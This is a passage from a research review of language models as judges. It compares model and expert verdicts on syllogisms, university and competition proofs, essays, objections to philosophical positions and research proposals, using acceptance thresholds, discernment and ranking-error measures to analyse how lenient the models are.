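The majority table shows that Opus separated the 17 items the majority accepted from the 24 that Opus rejected. It does not show whether Opus could separate those 17 from the 19 disputed items, because Opus accepted all 36.

Suppose a researcher made Opus stricter until it accepted only 17 items, so that its acceptance rate matched the majority's exactly. If Opus rated the 17 items that the majority accepted above all the disputed ones, it would now agree with the majority on all sixty. If it rated the 36 items it originally accepted as equally convincing, it would in effect drop 19 of them at random and keep only about 8 of the majority's 17. Agreement would rise slightly, from 68% to about 70%, but kappa would fall from 0.42 to about 0.26.

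The importance scores give some reason to expect a result between these extremes. Opus and the human raters scored each item from 1, for a trivial edge case, to 5, for a fundamental flaw. Their scores correlate moderately, which suggests that Opus can grade the items more finely than its yes-or-no verdicts show. But the correlation covers all sixty items, so it may come mostly from the difference between the accepted and rejected ones. Importance also differs from validity, since a counterexample can clearly succeed and still be a trivial edge case.

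Asking Opus how confident it was in each verdict would give a more direct test. A six-step scale from "certainly invalid" to "certainly valid" has five possible thresholds, each with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how many good items a judge must reject to exclude more bad ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies this method to language models. The ratings would also show whether the two bell curves are equally wide. For the sixty counterexamples, the most informative comparison would be between Opus's confidence in the 17 items that the majority accepted and in the 19 disputed ones.

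## Model judges of syllogisms and mathematical proofs

When Opus accepts a counterexample that most human raters reject, there is no answer key to show who is right. Logic and mathematics have more definite answers, so researchers can count how often a model judge accepts an invalid argument. Some models do this often, while others mostly err by rejecting valid ones.

### Belief bias in syllogisms

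A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives the example "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would make cats flowers because they need water too. But the conclusion is true, which tempts people to accept the argument. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. It also leads people to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk."

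Poddar and colleagues asked 14 models to judge 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each by replacing words with nonsense such as "blargs", swapping the premises, or both. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when validity and believability match, minus its accuracy when they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive bias, and the average was 11 percentage points. The four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, judged at least 99% of the syllogisms correctly and had a bias of less than 2 points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, had a bias of 47 points.

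That measure does not show whether a model accepts too much. Most conclusions in the test were unbelievable or nonsensical, and the study counts both as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 syllogisms in which validity and believability agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 in which they conflict are valid. A judge that rejected everything would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, for an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting about 9% of the syllogisms although 47.5% were valid. Its general tendency to reject accounts for about 43 of the 47 points of its apparent belief bias.

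The published precision and recall figures make it possible to calculate the two kinds of error separately.

| Model | Invalid syllogisms accepted | Valid syllogisms rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | under 1% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 84% |
| Average of all 14 models | 12% | 25% |

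On average, the models rejected valid syllogisms twice as often as they accepted invalid ones. Only Gemma and Qwen3-Next Instruct accepted more syllogisms than were valid. The two versions of Qwen3-Next erred in opposite directions, so even closely related models can differ greatly in leniency.

### How plausibility affects verdicts on validity

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided the imbalance by using equal numbers of plausible and implausible conclusions and reporting accuracy separately for each combination of validity and plausibility. They tested ten Qwen and Gemma models, first asking for an immediate verdict and then for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows average results across the ten models.

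| Syllogism | Error | Immediate verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | Accepted | 20% | 8% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | Accepted | 7% | 3% |
| Valid, plausible conclusion | Rejected | 2% | 1% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | Rejected | 36% | 8% |

Plausible conclusions made the models more willing to accept both valid and invalid arguments. Even so, the most common error was rejecting a valid argument with an implausible conclusion. Some models were much more lenient than the average. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 32.5% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 2% of those with implausible ones.

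Neither study tested people on the same syllogisms, so we cannot tell from these rates whether models are more biased than humans, but the bias is in the same direction. The reanalysis of human experiments by Trippas and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggests that in people, too, believability mostly changes how willing they are to accept an argument.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations from cases where a model answered "valid", did the same for "invalid", and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and adding it to the activations makes the model more likely to answer "valid". They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking models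 whether statements were true.

The validity and plausibility directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between about 0.5 and 0.6 in the two models that the paper examines most closely (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The validity direction had little similarity to those of two unrelated concepts used as controls. Adding the plausibility direction to the models' activations changed many verdicts about validity, so the models' representation of plausibility can affect these verdicts. Models with more similar directions tended to have a stronger bias. Shifting the activations of Qwen2.5-32B away from those typical of plausibility judgements removed most of the bias and left accuracy about the same.

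Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible. Most valid arguments people write down also have true premises, so models are rarely trained on valid arguments with false premises. They have not tested this explanation.

A failed counterexample can also consist entirely of believable statements, like the invented one about the town library that lends power tools. A model that judged by the story's plausibility might accept it anyway, but no study has tested whether this happens with counterexamples.

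### Translation and convention

A majority vote among fairly accurate models can still accept invalid arguments more often than it rejects valid ones. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) took a majority vote over five combinations of model and prompt on 960 syllogisms. The vote accepted about 9% of the invalid syllogisms and rejected 4% of the valid ones, with little difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions.

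Akinfaderin and Diallo also had a model translate each syllogism into logical notation, which a program then checked. This method rejected 48% of the valid syllogisms and accepted only 2% of the invalid ones. The program made no logical mistakes, so the errors came from the translation. For example, the model misread a premise saying that there are no humans that are not made of glass as saying that no human is made of glass. A mistranslation like this usually makes a valid argument invalid, but it rarely makes an invalid one valid.

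Even in logic, some answers depend on a convention. Suppose that no unicorns are tame and all unicorns are horses. The conclusion that some horses are not tame follows only if at least one unicorn exists. Akinfaderin and Diallo assume that such categories have members, because the labels in their dataset are based on that assumption, but modern logicians usually do not assume this.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, discuss a further example from reasoning about obligation: if someone has to post a letter, then they have to either post it or burn it. Standard deontic logic, the formal theory of obligation, counts this inference as valid, although it sounds wrong. The same theory rejects the inference from permission to eat an apple or a banana to permission to eat an apple, which sounds fine. A model that accepts this second inference disagrees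 with the formal answer but may be following ordinary usage. Ozeki and colleagues also found real inconsistency, with even the best models they tested often failing to apply the rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

### University-level proofs

Grading a mathematical proof is closer to judging a counterexample, because the grader has to read a longer text and decide whether it succeeds. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses 272 problems from ten areas of mathematics, at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote a proof for each problem, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's proofs, and a third settled disagreements. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a proof passed with 0.9 or more. A score of 0.9 allowed a small oversight, such as a missing edge case,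 but not a logical error.

Seven model judges graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and DeepSeek-V3 72.2%. These pass rates understate the judges' errors, because wrongly failed proofs offset some of the wrongly passed ones. Among the proofs that the experts failed, Llama passed 74.8%, DeepSeek 39.6% and GPT-5.2 Pro 38.0%. DeepSeek also failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed.

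Those figures come from a rubric that allowed standard graduate-level theorems and obvious steps. The judges also graded every proof with a stricter "course-specific" rubric, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. Gonzalez and colleagues report both error rates for all seven judges under this stricter rubric. The table adds discernment (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c), calculated as in the previous section with the experts' verdicts as the standard.

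| Judge, stricter rubric | Passed, of proofs the experts failed | Failed, of proofs the experts passed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 1.3 | −0.9 |
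| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 1.2 | −1.2 |

All seven judges leaned towards passing proofs, even with the stricter rubric. They differed more in their threshold for passing a proof than in how well they told correct proofs from flawed ones. Llama was the worst at telling them apart, but it passed so many flawed proofs mainly because its threshold was very low.

Claude Opus 4.5 passed 41.5% of the proofs that the experts failed, and it accepted 47% of the philosophical counterexamples that an individual human rater rejected. The tasks are so different that the similarity may be a coincidence. But these similar rates came with very different gaps in overall acceptance. On the proofs, the two error rates imply that Opus passed about 76%, only 8 percentage points more than the experts. On the counterexamples, the gap was 28 points. The experts failed only about a third of the proofs, whereas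 the human raters rejected about two thirds of the counterexamples, so Opus had many more chances to accept a counterexample that humans had rejected.

### Why flawed proofs passed

Gonzalez and colleagues read runs in which judges could write a critique as well as a score. The critiques often described serious mistakes in proofs that the judges then passed or scored too generously. In these cases the judges found the flaw but underestimated how serious it was. Judges were still lenient when asked for a simple pass or fail, so the six-step scale was not the cause.

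Other judges relied too much on the problem being correct. One abstract algebra problem was to prove a false statement. Some solvers submitted proofs that used invented algebraic facts. The experts gave these proofs 0, but nearly every model judge gave them 0.9.

The same trust could make a judge too harsh. A problem about networks required a proof that two conditions were equivalent to a third, although part of this claim is false. One solver pointed this out and gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as correct but scored the answer 0.75, below the pass mark, because the task was to prove the claim. Gemini 3 Pro also deducted marks but passed the answer. This mistake should be less likely when the task is to judge whether a counterexample works.

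Partial credit raised some scores without affecting the pass rate. When a solver returned only an error message, the experts gave it 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave 0.25 or 0.5, partly for restating the problem. Average scores therefore make a judge look more lenient than its pass-or-fail decisions do.

Heavy mathematical formatting also seems to have influenced some judges. Qwen and Llama gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with a higher density of LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so LaTeX density explains at most about 3% of the variation in either model's scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had no significant correlation with LaTeX density.

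Judges hardly favoured proofs from their own model family. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated this effect while holding constant the experts' score and each judge's general strictness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest effect was 0.03 points, for Gemini, and the effect for Claude was −0.002. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the Claude proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 graded them, so the Claude result does not show whether Opus favours its own text, as it may have done with the counterexamples.

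### The effect of a stricter rubric

The stricter rubric changed the results only slightly. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 34.4% of the proofs that the experts failed, down from 38.0%, and Llama passed 72.1%, down from 74.8%. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judges' own standards for a good proof largely overrode the instructions, and that more detailed prompts will bring diminishing returns.

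The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the experts graded only with the more permissive rubric. A judge that followed the stricter rubric perfectly would fail some proofs the experts had passed, so it could agree with them less. DeepSeek seems to have partly followed the stricter rubric, since it failed 16.1% of the proofs the experts passed, up from 12.3%. The added rule also targeted advanced theorems, not the logical gaps the judges were overlooking. A rubric aimed at those gaps might therefore work better, and other methods for stricter proof grading have had some success.

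### Competition proofs

Model judges can do better when the problems and grading rules are clearer. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people graded more than 5,000 proofs written by models, mostly for high-school competition problems. The graders had qualified for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, and their instructions specified which omissions were acceptable. GPT-5 matched the human verdicts on 90.8% of the proofs it was tested on. When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

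This shows that a model can judge some kinds of proof about as reliably as a trained person. The model could still be lenient, since overall accuracy counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together.

Human verdicts on proofs can also be wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues traced most disagreements between their graders to errors that one of them had missed, and estimated that each grader was wrong about 5% of the time. When a model fails a proof that a person passed, the model may have found an error the person missed. This could also explain some of the apparent harshness in *QEDBench*, although most of its problems had two expert graders.

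### When models are harsher than people

Leniency in *QEDBench* varied by subject. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, Llama's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts' and Qwen's was 0.30 higher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs 0.18 higher than the experts in its most lenient subject. In complex analysis, which studies functions of complex numbers, DeepSeek scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. DeepSeek's average scores in other subjects were as much as 0.20 higher than the experts'.

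Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted routine steps in complex analysis without a full derivation, while the models penalised the omission. Proofs in combinatorics often have to construct something new, and the models may have rewarded constructions that looked rigorous but did not work. Some subjects have few problems (graph theory has 19), so the exact differences are uncertain.

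Language models often seem to grade essays harshly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares human ratings with those of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It uses seven collections of texts rated on ordered levels, including learners' essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower ratings on average than the human raters did.

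The difference was largest for the essays. Human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the models put more than 4.2% there. The models gave exactly the same level as the human raters in 14% to 30% of cases, whereas individual human raters matched the average of the others in 51%.

Part of this harshness comes from rounding. Nearly half of the average human ratings for the essays fell exactly between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. This makes the models look about a quarter of a level harsher than they would against the unrounded averages. Rounding cannot explain why the models almost never used the top levels.

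Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters shared conventions missing from the written rubric, such as how many mistakes a good essay by a learner may contain. They reached this explanation after inspecting the errors and have not tested it. Asking the models to reason longer, or replacing them with more expensive models from the same companies, did not change the pattern on any of the six collections. In the Brazilian essay study from the previous section, results were mixed, with one model harsher than the human graders and another more lenient.

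How permissive a model is therefore depends on both the model and the subject. Opus's record on proofs makes its high acceptance rate on counterexamples less surprising, but another model could be stricter on the same sixty items, as could Opus on a different philosophical task.

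## Model ratings of objections to philosophical positions

Like counterexamples and unlike proofs, objections to philosophical positions have no answer key that settles whether they succeed, but researchers can compare a model's ratings of them with experts' ratings. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), which contains 951 objections, called critiques, to 442 positions in ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts rated each one, usually spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short text.

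### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, can often agree about how well an objection to it works, even though nobody can say for certain whether the theory is correct. For example, utilitarians have trouble comparing infinite amounts of welfare. This is a reasonable objection to a general statement of the theory, but it is nearly irrelevant to a version that explicitly covers only finite cases. Cooper and colleagues also point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, although both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important.

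Their own ratings give this idea some support. Four to six experts rated the same 52 critiques and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. Afterward, their ratings were within 0.3 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all but three of the critiques they had disagreed about most. They came to agree closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. But these experts worked together on the dataset, and a different group might have agreed less.

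Raters of arguments still have to take a view on some contested questions, for example when a position depends on the existence of God and a critique simply denies that God exists. They also rely on their own intuitions when a critique appeals to an imagined case, as a philosophical counterexample does.

The experts gave each critique seven ratings between 0 and 1.

| Rating | What the rater judges |
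|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

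Strength multiplied by centrality measures how much of the position a critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one would be enough for Z. Z then has a 75% chance. A critique that completely refutes X lowers this by a third, to 50%. Its strength is 1 and its centrality is about 1/3, so the product is about 1/3. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall rating.

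Raters often give different values for the two numbers but reach a similar product. For example, one critique of a position defending approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, argues that voters would still have to think strategically. Four raters put the critique's strength between 0.55 and 0.94, but their products ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34. A successful counterexample to a definition should score high on both numbers, because a single exception refutes a definition that allows none.

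### A bad objection that Claude Opus 4 rated highly

Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. One position in the dataset tries to do so with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is deductively valid, and the position is that both premises are purely descriptive. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection worthless, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated it excellent.

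| Rating | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The critique is mistaken because Premise 1 reports Aunt Dahlia's moral belief without making a moral claim. The word "ought" appears only as part of what she believes. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept the premise, and so can someone who thinks there are no moral obligations.

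The moral claim is in premise 2. If Aunt Dahlia has beliefs about what people ought to do, calling all her beliefs true endorses those moral beliefs. If premise 2 covered only her beliefs about horse racing, the conclusion would no longer follow, even though premise 1 would still contain the word "ought". Another critique in the dataset makes this objection to premise 2, and the same three experts rated it between 0.95 and 1 overall.

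Opus 4 identified premise 1 as a description of a belief but still accepted the objection, on the grounds that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". The objection is right that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", and wrong only about why. A judge that gave more weight to an objection's conclusion than to its reason would make the same mistake, much as the models in the previous section accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. One example cannot show that Opus 4 did this.

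Cooper and colleagues chose this case because it was one of Opus 4's largest errors, so it does not show how often the model rated objections this generously. They describe it as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

### Differences between experts and models

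To compare ratings, Cooper and colleagues combine the differences between two raters into one error:

error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the two raters. If the expert finds a critique too unclear to assess, the error includes only the differences in clarity and overall rating. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques, gave the first objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality. Opus 4's error on it is therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73. The model's average error on the whole dataset was 0.24.

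Three other experts rated some of the critiques that Cooper rated. Their ratings were closer to hers than GPT-5's were. GPT-5 was the best model in the 2025 paper.

| Expert | Critiques | Expert's average error | GPT-5's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The gap is clearest for Oesterheld, who rated the most critiques. For Kastner, the two averages' margins of error overlap. On the 52 critiques the experts discussed, their first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13, and GPT-5's differed by 0.17. That comparison favours the experts, because their own revised ratings make up the average.

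A rating 0.2 too high counts the same as one 0.2 too low, so we can't tell from these errors whether GPT-5 was too generous or too harsh. But the errors do suggest that many models had trouble with the general level of the ratings. The experts' overall ratings averaged a little over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a judge that gave every critique this average. A model could do worse than this judge because its ratings are too high or too extreme.

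### The effect of extra reasoning

Cooper and colleagues also measured how well models rank critiques. They took pairs of critiques of the same position and checked whether the model gave the higher rating to the one the expert rated higher. If the model reversed the order, the penalty was the difference between the expert's two ratings. A tie received half that penalty, and the correct order received none. The *ranking error* is the average penalty. It was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.099 for Opus 4 and 0.080 for GPT-5.

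Many models can reason at length before they answer, which companies call "thinking". Ten comparisons of similar models with and without thinking showed little benefit. It lowered the ranking error in six, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The largest decrease was 0.015 and the largest increase was 0.014, both within the margin of error.

The prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the versions without the reasoning feature wrote out some reasoning. The results therefore don't show that reasoning is useless for judging arguments. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train the feature mainly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy.

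Newer models may benefit more from written reasoning before they give a rating. In a small test with Claude Opus 4.8, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports a ranking error of 0.065 for immediate ratings and 0.050 for ratings after written reasoning. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model, the error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100.

### Why a better score can hide a lenient judge

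By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. One checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example that it never considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations such as dealing with a near copy of oneself. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and each of the other tests for 20%.

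An ideal judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA, because the expert ratings contain noise. The other two tests have ceilings at or near 100, so the ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or about 91. As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, give or take 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

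According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that rated every objection higher than the experts did, by the same amount each time, would still get a perfect score. A rising score therefore does not mean that models are becoming less permissive.

| Critique | Experts | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
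| A | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The lenient judge's ratings rise in exact proportion to the experts', so the correlation is 1. The judge also puts all four critiques in the right order, so its ranking error is 0. But if a rating of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance, the judge accepts all four critiques, while the experts accept only one.

The same could happen with the two objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument. Opus 4 rated the bad one 0.9. If it rated the good one higher, its ranking error on that pair was 0.

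Cooper and colleagues chose measures like these on purpose, because they do not consider it an interesting skill to know that the average critique deserves about 0.3 and not 0.6. The measures make sense for finding the best of several objections, but not for estimating what share of objections succeed, because a judge that overrates the average critique will overestimate that share.

The 2025 results show that a model can be better than another at ordering critiques but do worse when the level of its ratings also counts. Ranking error ignores that level, while combined error depends on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking error than GPT-5 nano (0.118 against 0.152) but a higher combined error (0.375 against 0.312).

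A model can also rank well but score too harshly. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5 and compared their ratings with those of 15 human raters per speech. The stronger models often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen 2.5 72B gave speeches by human debaters about 4, as the human raters did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, nearly two points less than people did.

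### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports clearer evidence of permissiveness. The researchers looked at how Qwen 3.6-27B rated LMCA critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, then trained the model on expert ratings of other critiques.

The researchers asked Qwen for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to everything it might write next, so they could average the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If 8 and 9 each have a probability of 50%, the rating is 8.5. This method always gives the same rating for the same text, and it lets researchers train a model on ratings alone, without expert explanations to imitate.

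The researchers trained Qwen with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, to move its digit probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If they had trained only on the average, Qwen could have produced a 4.5 by splitting its probability between 0 and 9. The bell curve prevents this and penalises small errors less than large ones.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and training lowered the ranking error on the test set every time. It closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8. The table shows the very weak critiques from one test set, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

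| Who wrote the critique | Critiques | Mean rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to 17 of the model-written critiques and 4 of the human-written ones. Qwen's ratings were more lenient for model-written critiques, but its average rating for bad human-written critiques was also far above the expert's.

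Selecting the critiques that an expert rated lowest makes some overrating inevitable, because a judge that disagrees with a rating near 0 can hardly go lower, but this can't explain averages as high as 0.62 and 0.72. A judge that gave every critique the experts' average rating from the 2025 paper would have given these about 0.3, and Qwen's ratings were about twice that.

The instructions may have contributed. Qwen received a short prompt in which 0 means the critique poses no real problem for the argument. The experts used a much longer rubric with several rules that favour low ratings. For example, a critique gets a very low rating if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. It also gets little or no credit for a generic complaint or for a point that anyone who held the position would already know. Qwen might have been stricter if it had been given these rules,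 but the study did not test this.

Training lowered Qwen's ratings and also made it better at telling good critiques from weak ones. Its ranking error fell, which would not have happened if training had only reduced every rating by the same amount. Most of the improvement came from recognising weak critiques. The table does not show how many good critiques the trained judge still rated at 0.9 or more, so we cannot tell whether it became too strict.

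### Style, selection and paraphrase

The difference between 29% and 10% may exaggerate how much Qwen favours model-written text. To build LMCA, Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques and had their best model judges rate them. They kept mainly critiques on which the judges disagreed, plus some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. A disproportionate number of the weak model-written critiques in the dataset had therefore already fooled a model judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges this but considers the effect fairly weak, because nobody selected the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

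A model could also get good results on this dataset by learning to recognise the author's style, without following the argument. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

To test for this, the researchers who trained Qwen had it rate reworded versions of the critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one, and both gave the reworded critiques almost the same ratings as the originals. The improvement therefore does not depend on the exact wording. It could still depend on cues that survive rewording, as the researchers acknowledge, and length might be one of them.

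Translation into Mandarin gave mixed results, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. The researchers may have stopped training too early. They made three passes through the training data, though they tried twelve for one test set.

| Ranking error on one test set | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After 3 passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
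| After 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer training used only 262 critiques, so a few hundred expert ratings can improve a judge considerably. But the judge learns to predict the ratings of a small group of experts, mostly those of Emery Cooper. If her standards are unusually strict, the trained judge's will be too. The study did not test the judge on counterexamples to definitions, and training is only one of several ways to make a judge stricter.

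### Choosing between two proposals

When a judge has to choose the better of two texts, its threshold for accepting a text no longer matters. A lenient judge that would accept both still has to pick one, so its choice depends only on how well it can tell which text is better and on biases such as favouring whichever comes first.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) applied this method, with ties allowed, to short arguments about 20 debate topics. The best of 12 open-weight models agreed moderately with people's choices (kappa 0.49). Only one person judged each pair, so there is no figure for agreement between people.

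*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applied the method to AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the research proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussions agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

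Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often based their choice on this anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Reversing the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, although the final results average over both orders.

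The comparison with people slightly favors the researchers, because only they could discuss the proposals. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, a team member accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

Baig and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, as did Claude Opus 5, which had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Judging a proposal involves predicting whether the research would work, which judging a critique of a philosophical argument rarely requires, so a model could do badly on TASTE and still judge counterexamples well.

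## Persuasive explanations and model-written text

Opus may have accepted weak counterexamples partly because of how they were worded or who wrote them. A counterexample can be long, fluent or confidently worded, and it can come with an argument that it succeeds. Opus also wrote every counterexample in Drucker and Mahowald's comparison with human raters. No known experiment has varied these features for philosophical counterexamples, but researchers have varied some of them on other tasks.

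### Explanations that support wrong answers

In October 2026, Cai and colleagues gave 14 model judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the 180 answers, 96 of which were wrong. Each judge graded the same answers with and without an explanation of 80 to 100 words.

One question, for example, asked which country on a chart ended with the second-lowest GDP per capita. The explanation for the answer "Ethiopia" was that Pakistan's line finishes lowest and Ethiopia's is just above it. A judge could check this against the chart, but could also accept the answer because the explanation sounds right.

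The table shows averages over the 14 judges, with changes in the acceptance threshold (c) and discernment (d′) relative to no explanation.

| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
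| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
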